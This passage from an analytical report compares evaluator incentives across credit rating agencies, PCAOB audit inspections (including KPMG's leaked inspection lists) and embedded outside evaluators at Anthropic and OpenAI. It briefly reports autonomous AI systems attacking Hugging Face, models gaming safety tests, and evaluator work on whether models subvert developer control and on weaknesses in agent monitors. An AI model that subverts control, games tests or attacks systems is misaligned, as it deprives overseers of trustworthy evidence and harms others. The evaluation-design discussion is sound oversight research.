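A correct rating can count as a false warning in this sense, because most junk bonds survive any given year. If a correct rating implies a 4% chance of default within the year, 96% of such ratings will count as false warnings. Since defaults were rare, the measure comes close to counting junk ratings a second time. It gave a much larger increase than the first estimate, which suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results when they allowed two years for a default,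 but the longer window only reduces the number of correct ratings counted as false warnings. Their data could not show a fall in false passes, because no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year of its rating, before or after the Act.

Market prices provide a separate test, because they should fall if investors learn something new from a downgrade. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.023% around downgrades before the Act and 0.654% after it. Share prices fell by 2.461% relative to the market before the Act and 1.248% after it, though that difference is only marginally significant. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

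Prices reacted less after the Act partly because downgrades became smaller, averaging 1.17 grades for the bonds in this test compared with 1.41 before. If prices fall in proportion to the size of a downgrade, this accounts for nearly half of the weaker reaction in bond prices and about a quarter of that in share prices. The median fall in bond prices hardly changed, from 0.251% before the Act to 0.246% after, so the change in the average fall comes mainly from the downgrades that moved prices most.

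### Why liability can make agencies pessimistic

Investors rarely sue over a rating that was too low, so an agency's expected fine for a false alarm is close to zero. By the threshold formula, an agency that cared only about fines would call every doubtful bond junk. The risk that issuers may take their business elsewhere after a low rating discourages this. Suppose an agency weighing lost business against fines gives high ratings to bonds with up to a 20% chance of being bad. If a new law doubles the expected fine, that threshold falls to 10%.

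In this calculation, the commercial pressure that inflates ratings is also the only limit on the agency's pessimism. If the lower threshold of 10% suits investors, the law has corrected an inflated standard, but if 20% was already right, the agency now gives poor ratings to too many sound bonds.

Dimitrov and colleagues also draw on a theory of reputation from Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*. Morris describes a social scientist who thinks affirmative action is a bad policy but recommends it anyway, for fear of seeming racist and losing influence over later decisions. Applied to ratings, the argument runs as follows:

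1. Half of all bonds are sound. An agency has private evidence about each bond, and the evidence is right 80% of the time.
2. Investors think the agency is equally likely to be honest or captured. An honest agency wants them to make good decisions, while a captured one wants them to buy every bond.
3. If a captured agency rates every bond highly and an honest one follows its evidence, only an honest agency ever gives a low rating. A high rating makes investors more suspicious even when it proves right. Their belief that the agency is honest falls from 50% to 44% if the bond turns out sound, and to 17% if it turns out bad.
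4. An honest agency wants investors to trust it in future, so it has a reason to give low ratings to some bonds that it believes are sound.
5. Investors realise this and pay less attention to low ratings.

Suppose the honest agency gives low ratings to half of the bonds it believes are sound. A bond with a low rating used to have an 80% chance of being bad, and now has only a 60% chance. A bond with a high rating still has an 80% chance of being sound. This fits the finding that investors' reactions to downgrades weakened but their reactions to upgrades did not. Morris shows that if the agency cares enough about its reputation, investors end up learning nothing from its ratings.

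In Morris's model, concern for reputation also makes captured advisers less biased and helps the people they advise learn whom to trust. Either benefit can outweigh the lost information, so Morris does not conclude that concern for reputation is harmful overall. The model does not include lawsuits, but Dimitrov and colleagues connect the two by arguing that the Act made high ratings more likely to look biased and attract scrutiny.

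The test of this theory builds on Becker and Milbourn's earlier finding that Moody's and S&P protect their reputations more in industries where Fitch competes less, because they have more future profit to lose there. If reputation explains the change, the change should be largest in those industries. If the Act simply removed inflated ratings, the change should be largest where Fitch is strong, because ratings there were already more inflated.

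| Change after the Act | Industries with the lowest Fitch share | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a junk rating | 2.27 times as high | No significant change |
| Odds of a false warning | 8.21 times as high | 1.35 times as high |
| Fall in bond price around a downgrade | From 1.485% to 0.402% | From 0.869% to 0.904% |
| Fall in share price around a downgrade | From 3.890% to 0.914% | From 2.138% to 1.472% |

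The contrast supports the reputation theory. It also implies that the Act did little to reduce inflated ratings in the industries where they were most common. But the sample covers only 11 industries, so few of them can be in the low-Fitch group at any time, and the group's later bond-price figure is based on 148 downgrades. Some other change in those industries could have produced the same pattern.

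### Studies that found better ratings

Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2023), in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 1,180 downgrades between January 2003 and May 2014. They divided bonds into simple and complex using three definitions, based on whether the issuer was a financial company, how many lines of business it had and how many places it operated in. They treated the crisis as a separate period. The table shows the average fall in bond prices around a downgrade, with the range across the three definitions.

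| Period | Simple issuers | Complex issuers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 0.50% to 0.53% | 0.46% to 0.52% |
| During the crisis | 0.96% to 2.11% | 1.43% to 2.33% |
| After the Act | 0.73% to 0.96% | 0.10% to 0.31% |

Downgrades of simple issuers had become more informative than in the years before the crisis. Jankowitsch and colleagues found no significant change in how informative downgrades of complex issuers were after controlling for other factors. Two other measures were consistent with this. After the Act, bond yields gave less advance warning of simple issuers' downgrades, so the downgrades contained more news. Yields on simple issuers' new bonds also followed ratings more closely.

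Jankowitsch and colleagues explain the difference with a theory from *Rating agencies in the face of regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013). When regulations favour highly rated bonds, issuers will pay for a high rating even if it contains no information, so an agency can skip the research and inflate the rating. The Act made this less attractive, but research on a complex company may still cost more than it is worth to the agency.

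Much of the conflict with Dimitrov and colleagues comes from the choice of baseline. Their "before" period includes the crisis, and about 55% of its downgrades occurred between January 2008 and July 2010, when prices reacted most. If a downgrade lowered bond prices by 0.5% before the crisis and by 1.5% during it, the average for the period would be 1.05%, close to the 1.023% they report. Their figure for the later period, 0.654%, is lower than this average but higher than the assumed 0.5% before the crisis.

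The two studies also measure different things. Jankowitsch and colleagues did not test whether ratings had become lower than companies' condition warranted, so agencies could have become harsher overall even as their downgrades of simple companies provided more new information.

In *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields*, Johnson, Abbas and LaFontant examined S&P's ratings of US states' bonds from 2004 to 2014. After the Dodd-Frank Act, the ratings were higher and more stable, with fewer downgrades and more upgrades, and bond yields were lower. They conclude that the Act disciplined S&P without making it defensive, and they think defensive pessimism may occur only in medium-risk markets. State bonds are very safe and usually have ratings from all three large agencies, so issuers have little opportunity to shop for favorable ratings.

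A simpler explanation is that another part of the Act requires each agency's symbols to mean the same thing for every kind of bond, so an AAA state should be as safe as an AAA company. If S&P had judged states more harshly than companies, it would have had to raise the states' ratings even without the threat of lawsuits. Johnson and colleagues discuss this requirement and trace it to an earlier bill on the fair rating of state and local bonds. Higher ratings are not necessarily more accurate, and states default too rarely for anyone to check.

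### The law or the aftermath of the crisis

The crisis had damaged the agencies' reputations, which gave them reason to become stricter even without a new law. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results for ratings and false warnings after adding measures of the economy and the stock market to their models. They also examined the aftermath of the 2001 recession, when ratings had also become lower and false warnings more common. Those changes were not concentrated where Fitch was weak, and share prices reacted to downgrades much as before. Lower ratings alone are therefore poor evidence that the Act caused the later change. The concentration where Fitch was weak and the change in share price reactions are better evidence, though a mild recession is an imperfect guide to what follows a severe one.

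Dimitrov and colleagues also varied the start date of the "after" period. The odds of a false warning in that period were 1.14 times the earlier odds with a start in July 2009, when the first version of the bill appeared, 1.42 times with a start in December 2009 and 1.84 times with a start in July 2010. They attribute this rise to growing certainty that the bill would pass. But the figure reaches 2.19 with a start in May 2011, ten months after the bill passed. The SEC proposed further rules that month, which may have contributed, but a gradual trend towards stricter ratings would produce the same rise.

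The end of the fair-disclosure exemption could explain the weaker downgrades without any defensive pessimism. Agencies had been exempt from a rule that restricts what private information companies can give to selected outsiders. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017), managers who share less with agencies are likely to hold back bad news more than good. Downgrades would then reveal less and upgrades about as much as before, which is the pattern Dimitrov and colleagues found. But the end of the exemption would not explain the lower ratings.

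The improvement for simple companies may also have little to do with liability. Jankowitsch and colleagues found it mainly in bonds in which insurers and mutual funds held a small share. Ratings still affected what insurers and mutual funds could hold or how much capital they needed, while federal agencies were removing ratings from the rules for other investors. The new liability covered all the bonds, so it can't explain this difference by itself. Reducing the need for ratings may have improved them more than the threat of lawsuits did. The evidence is tentative because the researchers could not identify the bonds' other owners.

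Comparing agencies that face different pressures can help separate the Act's effects from the economy's. Toscano compared S&P with Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found that S&P's ratings were lower after the Act, according to the Mike Ilitch School of Business' *Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal*. Both agencies faced the same recovery, so economic conditions alone probably don't explain the result. Jankowitsch and colleagues cite Toscano's study as evidence that ratings became more informative, so lower ratings are not necessarily worse.

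### Less gaming and less information

None of these studies measured gaming directly. A stricter agency makes it harder for a weak issuer to get a high rating through shopping or commercial pressure, but it may also refuse high ratings to sound issuers. In the example based on Morris's model, the honest agency's caution cuts the share of bad bonds that get high ratings from 20% to 10%, but also cuts the share of sound bonds that get them from 80% to 40%. The difference between the two shares, which determines how much an issuer gains from being sound, falls from 60 percentage points to 30.

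Rating agencies' excessive caution can also affect issuers' decisions. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (2022) compares low-rated companies with similar unrated ones. After the Act, the rated companies cut borrowing and investment relative to the others, apparently because a further downgrade would have been costly. Companies that fear a downgrade regardless of their financial health will give up good projects, though some of the investment they cut may have been unwise.

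A penalty for overly pessimistic ratings would be hard to design, because a junk bond that pays in full does not prove its rating wrong. Only default rates across many bonds and years can show that an agency has been too harsh. The Act requires agencies to publish their rating records in a form that lets investors compare them. An agency whose junk bonds default much less often than it predicted may lose investors' confidence, but it has little reason to fear a lawsuit over bonds that paid.

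## Inspectors of auditors, and outside evaluators of AI companies

Investors can sue a rating agency only after they have lost money, but company auditors in the US can be inspected before any loss occurs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sends inspectors to accounting firms to examine their recent audits. AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their safety work, but no similar board inspects those outsiders.

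An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. The auditor is the evaluator, the company is the evaluated party and the investors are the principals. The auditor has a conflict of interest because the company pays it and can replace it if it finds too much fault. Rating agencies have the same conflict.

### How the board inspects an audit

Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett explain in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2015) that the profession paid for these peer reviews, which took place only once every three years even at the largest firms. Critics doubted the reviewers' independence and thought enforcement was weak. Scandals at Enron, WorldCom and elsewhere discredited the system. The PCAOB, which replaced peer review, gets most of its money from listed companies and is overseen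 by the SEC. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

*The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* describes how an inspection works. The board picks a sample of finished audits, favouring those it considers risky. A team of former auditors spends about a week on each one, reading the files and questioning the people who did the work. The inspectors check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. If they think it didn't, and the firm's reply doesn't change their minds, they record a deficiency. The public report describes the deficiencies but does not name the clients.

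The firm must then do the missing work and correct its methods in later audits. Inspectors may also criticise a firm's general quality controls, but the board publishes those criticisms only if the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months.

Inspectors found deficiencies in 27% of 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012. The rate for all audits was probably lower, because the board looks for audits that are likely to have problems. Inspectors can record a deficiency even if the accounts turn out to be correct, so inspections hold firms accountable mainly for procedure. In Gujarat, by contrast, engineers could repeat an auditor's reading and compare the numbers.

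### Do inspections improve audits?

Every American firm that audits listed companies is subject to inspection, so researchers have no uninspected American group for comparison. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) instead compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the US. The board is supposed to inspect them too, but some governments refuse to admit its inspectors. Auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also manipulated profits less. The two groups of auditors had not differed noticeably before inspections began, and the result held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

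More warnings and reported weaknesses could also mean that auditors had become defensive, as rating agencies may have when Congress made them easier to sue. The fall in profit manipulation is better evidence because it concerns the accounts themselves.

Warnings are also a doubtful sign of good work, because *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* reports that audits ending in a warning about the client's survival were more likely to have deficiencies. Auditors may look less carefully once they have given the warning, since it lowers their risk of a lawsuit. Troubled companies may also keep worse records. Corrections to published accounts were a better sign of a deficient audit. But all the public measures together explained only 6% to 15% of the variation in whether an audit had a deficiency, so any study that relies on them measures audit quality imprecisely.

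Gipper and colleagues instead measured investors' trust, by how far a company's share price moved over three days for a given difference between its announced profit and analysts' median forecast. The more investors believe the accounts, the further the same surprise should move the price. They compared American companies with foreign companies listed in the US, whose auditors the board did not inspect at first. The price response among the American companies rose by almost 20% relative to the others. This increase became statistically significant after the board published its first, limited inspections of 2003, and grew stronger after the full inspections of 2004.

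Sarbanes-Oxley made many other changes at the same time. To separate the effect of inspections, Gipper and colleagues studied small accounting firms, which the board first inspected at different times over three years. They compared companies whose auditor had already been inspected with those whose auditor had not. The response rose in this comparison too. It also rose at least as much among companies exempt from the Act's rule on auditing internal controls, and clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's former auditor, did not account for the result. Two of the three researchers had held positions at the PCAOB, though it did not fund the study.

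The study shows that investors trusted accounts more, but not whether that trust was justified. If a given earnings surprise used to move a share price by 2% and now moves it by 2.4%, a company that creates the same surprise by overstating its profit also gains more than before. Greater trust therefore helps investors only if the accounts have become harder to falsify.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) comes closer to measuring accuracy. Larger American companies must have an auditor assess their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Between 2005 and 2009, auditors gave fewer and fewer adverse opinions on these controls, while more companies with seriously misstated accounts received clean opinions. In 2010 the board told its inspectors to pay more attention to these audits. DeFond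 and Lennox found that where inspectors reported more deficiencies in the audits, auditors later issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts were misstated at the time. Those clients deserved adverse opinions, so auditors were giving fewer false passes, not just treating all clients more harshly.

DeFond and Lennox presented their result as an exception to earlier research, which had generally found little evidence that inspections improved American audits. Auditors told interviewers that many deficiencies were just differences of professional judgment, a description the board rejects. Some of the null results may be due to the lack of an uninspected comparison group and to the weak public measures. But there are also good reasons why inspections might achieve little. The audits that inspectors choose may be atypical, so correcting the faults in them would do little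 for the rest. Stricter auditing also raises fees and produces more adverse opinions, both of which make a client more likely to dismiss its auditor.

Clients put little pressure on auditors to improve. Studies that DeFond and Lennox cite found little sign that American companies leave an auditor after a critical inspection report. That pressure comes mostly from the board's penalties and from the damage a critical report does to the careers of the auditors involved.

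### The firm that knew which audits to fix

An auditor whose career is at risk can do better work on every audit or try to find out which audits the inspectors will read. Partners at large firms told researchers that they could not predict which audits the board would choose, but some people at KPMG knew in advance.

According to the SEC's 2019 order against KPMG, the firm had been getting poor inspection results, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Contacts at the board later leaked the lists of KPMG audits that inspectors would examine in 2016 and 2017. Senior KPMG staff used the lists to review those audits again and improve the files before the inspectors came. The scheme ended in 2017, after a partner who had received a tip reported it and KPMG informed the authorities. The firm paid a $50 million penalty. The SEC also found that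 KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training tests, some of which covered professional ethics and standards.

Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits, 30% of them deficient, and inspectors examine 50 chosen at random. Each audit has a 5% chance of inspection, so if a careless audit saves the firm 10, a penalty above 200 makes carelessness unprofitable. If the list of 50 leaks to the firm beforehand, the firm knows the other 950 won't be inspected, and no penalty can deter carelessness in those. If it then repairs two-thirds of the deficient audits on the list, inspectors find deficiencies in 10% of their sample, while the true rate across the firm is still 29%.

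The repaired audits may really have improved, but the repairs misled the board and investors about the firm's other audits, since both took the sample as evidence about the whole firm. Keeping secret which audits will be inspected is therefore as important as the size of the penalty. That secrecy depends on the board's own staff, some of whom may hope to work for the firms they inspect.

### From 26% to 8% in two years

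A deficiency rate can also fall because inspectors become more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) summarises the reports that the PCAOB published in August 2026 on Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. These Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. Inspectors found deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. KPMG had the highest rate in 2025, at 13%, but this was lower than any of the four firms' rates in 2024.

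Luck is not a plausible explanation for the improvement between 2024 and 2025. The article puts the odds of it happening by chance at 1 in 6,000 for EY and 1 in 14,000 for the four firms together. But the calculation assumes the inspected audits are random samples, which they are not. If the board chose less risky audits in 2025, the rate could have fallen without any change in the firms' work or the inspectors' standards.

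The article, from September 2026, suggests that inspections may have become laxer. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members, cut the board's budget and required it to reduce its staff. A law firm told its clients that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings. When the rate fell in 2024, the board published a staff study of the improvement, but did not explain the much larger fall in 2025.

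The dates of the reports are also odd. A year earlier all four had the same date. This time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June, and EY's, which showed the most dramatic improvement, 22 July. Firms see a draft and have 30 days to contest it, after which the board may change the findings. A firm can then ask the SEC to review the final version. According to the article, it is plausible that some firms persuaded the board to remove deficiencies. SEC intervention is less likely, because the board would normally have posted a redacted report during an SEC review. The process is confidential, and the article describes these explanations as speculation.

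The rival explanation is that audits improved. Firms had good reason to improve after the bad results of 2022 and 2023, and the rate had fallen to 20% before the new leadership arrived. According to the article, this trend could have continued, bringing the rate down to between 14% and 17% in 2025. Only the rest of the fall, to 8%, needs another explanation, and it amounts to roughly 15 to 23 of the 256 audits inspected (64 at each firm). A real improvement combined with either a couple of dozen dropped findings or an easier sample would produce the published result.

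The appeals process is more likely to remove findings than to add them. A firm will contest a deficiency it considers unfair, but only the firm sees the draft, so nobody contests an omission. Even if the board decides each appeal fairly, its mistakes can only lower the published deficiency rate. Developers would have the same advantage if they challenged an LLM judge's unfavourable verdicts and accepted its favourable ones.

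Later corrections to clients' accounts would help settle the question, because fewer clients should have to restate their results if audits improved in 2025. Such corrections can take years to appear, so comparing the draft reports with the final ones would be quicker. According to the article, clients' audit committees may ask their auditors for the drafts, and Congress could demand them.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

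AI companies' safety claims have had even less outside scrutiny. In September 2026, after autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. In this arrangement, the AI company is the evaluated party, and the principals are the governments and members of the public who want to know how dangerous its models are.

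Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, as an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some evidence about safety would help competitors or malicious users, so evaluators examine that evidence in private and publish their conclusions. Evaluators should hold no shares in the company. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that it can't veto their conclusions.

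METR runs on donations and does not depend on Anthropic for its income. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. For its main assessment that autumn, METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data.

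In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions on risk. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to report that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

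The loss of evidence was greater than in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that report, METR wrote that no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

METR's record so far suggests that it has been willing to displease Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models could automate research, and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied heavily on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed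 an early-warning threshold.

But in both cases METR agreed with Anthropic on the most important point, that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a resident evaluator concludes that a model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, expects little from METR in such a dispute, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside. METR also said in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it did not intend to claim it had audited anything.

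The objection about authority is the most serious, because access can influence an evaluator as fees do. Suppose an evaluator would lose a reputation worth 100 if it reassured the public and a disaster followed, and would lose access worth 20 if it warned them. Warning would be its better option only if it put the chance of disaster above 20%. The public would want a warning at a far lower probability. If the company could not withdraw access, and the evaluator lost only 1 by warning, it would warn at anything above 1%. METR's donors and its right to publish reduce the pressure to stay silent, but they don't prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

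### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise.

Each organisation has a defined task:

- Apollo Research has placed a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice, and it will publish two reports.
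- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

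Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under them, neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. It can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce controls the rest of its report, may reveal which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the complete version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

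The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because a model can do harm inside a company before anyone outside has used it. The committee will still see those results. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the organisation being assessed.

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the pilot.

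NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics find the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. Assessors may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

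Under these terms, OpenAI helps to define the scope of the assessment, so it also knows in advance which training run, tests and documents the assessors will examine, the kind of information that KPMG had to obtain in secret. OpenAI could take special care with those. There is no evidence that it has done so, and an assessor could hardly work without agreeing on a scope. But findings about the chosen run are weak evidence about the others. METR's choice of the largest run reduces the problem, since that run is probably the one that matters most. Letting an assessor pick further runs at random, after training has finished, would reduce it more.

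*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. The PCAOB similarly keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months, but if the firm fixes the problems in that time, the PCAOB never publishes the criticisms. An assessor that publishes after the delay can report both the problem and the repair.

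The agreements include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists both among its protocols. The KPMG leak began when an employee of KPMG's inspector went to work for KPMG, and these rules address such moves.

### Who checks the outside evaluators

The table compares auditors and their inspectors with two of the AI evaluators whose terms are clearest.

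| Evaluator | Who selects it | Who pays | Who can check its work | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | The company it audits | The company | PCAOB inspectors, who see the files | Extra work, a public deficiency, possible penalties and lawsuits |
| PCAOB | Congress, by law | Mostly listed companies | The SEC | Firms can contest a deficiency, but nobody contests a missed one |
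| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors; Anthropic supplies models and offices | Anthropic, which sees the evidence; outsiders see only what remains after redaction | Loss of reputation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI and its board's safety committee | Loss of reputation |

The AI evaluators' funding creates less of a conflict of interest than accounting firms' funding does, but they face weaker outside checks. An outsider who doubts METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress can't repeat the calculation, because it used evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic can repeat it, but would have little reason to point out an error in its own favour.

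Some of their findings are easier to check than others. *Updates* also lists two exercises in which METR staff, helped in one case by a Redwood Research employee, spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. A company's engineers can confirm such a weakness by repeating the attack, so the evaluator can't easily invent one. A report of no weaknesses is harder to verify, because the attackers may not have tried hard enough. A second team could attack the same system without seeing the first team's results, and the weaknesses that only one team found would give an idea of how many both had missed.

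Overall judgments of risk have no comparable test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of auditing, for three reasons. Companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on a safety test because training taught it to game the test. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that a scientific community can develop the missing standards.

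PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with written auditing standards, but they still face complaints that their findings are matters of judgment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial substitute for such standards. A developer would state specific safety claims, and evaluators would try to verify or refute each one. Apollo's own work at OpenAI follows this pattern, with claims such as "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use". A single clear counterexample, which other people can examine, can refute that claim. Evaluators could still pass a false claim, because no amount of searching can prove it true, but a later incident would show which claim had been wrong and who had accepted it.

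Transluce will describe its working conditions using a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This helps readers judge how much an assessor could have seen, but checking whether the assessor interpreted the evidence correctly would require someone else with access to repeat part of the work. METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, with other organisations alongside it at each, so the companies could let one evaluator re-examine a random part of another's evidence.

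### Compulsory audits in Illinois

All these arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

A legal duty to be audited removes one source of pressure on auditors, because a developer can't respond to an unwelcome report by giving up audits. The duty alone doesn't stop a developer from looking for a more lenient auditor. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient in order to keep their clients, and each client will matter a great deal because there are only a handful of large developers to audit. Factories in Gujarat were also legally required to have audits, and the requirement did not keep their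 auditors honest.

The consequences of a wrong audit will also depend on whether anyone finds out. Developers could withhold confidential evidence from a regulator's inspectors on the grounds that disclosure would help competitors, the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Accounting firms also hold confidential information about their clients, and PCAOB inspectors read it without publishing it or naming the client. Inspectors of AI auditors could follow the same rule, provided that they chose which audits to inspect themselves and kept the list secret.

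## Scoring judges for accuracy, with and without known answers

A principal who knows the right answers can score a judge's verdicts as well as inspect its methods. Some scoring formulas, however, reward false certainty. Suppose a judge believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, and its score is the probability it gave to the true outcome. Reporting 0.7 yields an average score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Reporting 1 yields an average of 0.70, so the judge does better by claiming to be certain.

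A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives judges the highest expected pay when they report the probability they actually believe. The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the true outcome. These scores are never positive, and a score closer to zero is better. The table shows expected scores for a judge who believes the probability is 0.7.

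| Reported probability | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.76 |
| 0.99 | −1.39 |

The Brier score from the forecasting tournament is also proper. Lower scores are better, and the same judge expects a score of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.50 for reporting 0.9.

When a judge is fined for wrong verdicts, its verdicts show only whether its probability is above or below a threshold. A scoring rule gives the judge a reason to report the probability itself, and the principal can then choose the threshold. The judge can't protect itself by failing everything, because exaggerating its doubts also lowers its score.

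The rule also rewards effort. If closer inspection would leave the judge 95% sure one way or the other, its expected score rises from −0.61 to −0.20. When the principal checks a fifth of verdicts and the inspection costs the judge 10, each point of score must be worth at least about 121 to make the inspection worthwhile.

### Training judges to be right

A developer can also train a judge by using its accuracy score as a reward. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning in *J1*. They made 22,000 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer had the wrong result. For 17,000 everyday requests, a model produced the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the request. The judge wrote out its reasoning and chose an answer, then received a reward of 1 if it had chosen the better answer and 0 if it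 had not.

The table compares the percentage of correct verdicts before and after training for two sizes of Llama model. JudgeBench counts a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the right answer both when it is shown first and when it is shown second, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a checkable result | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
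| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| Human votes from Chatbot Arena | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

The gains on RewardBench are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used that test to choose which version of each judge to keep. The larger judge hardly improved at predicting human votes.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge only when it was right with the answers in both orders. On answers with a checkable result, this lowered the rate at which the smaller judge changed its verdict after a swap, from 37% to 29%, and reduced accuracy by less than a point.

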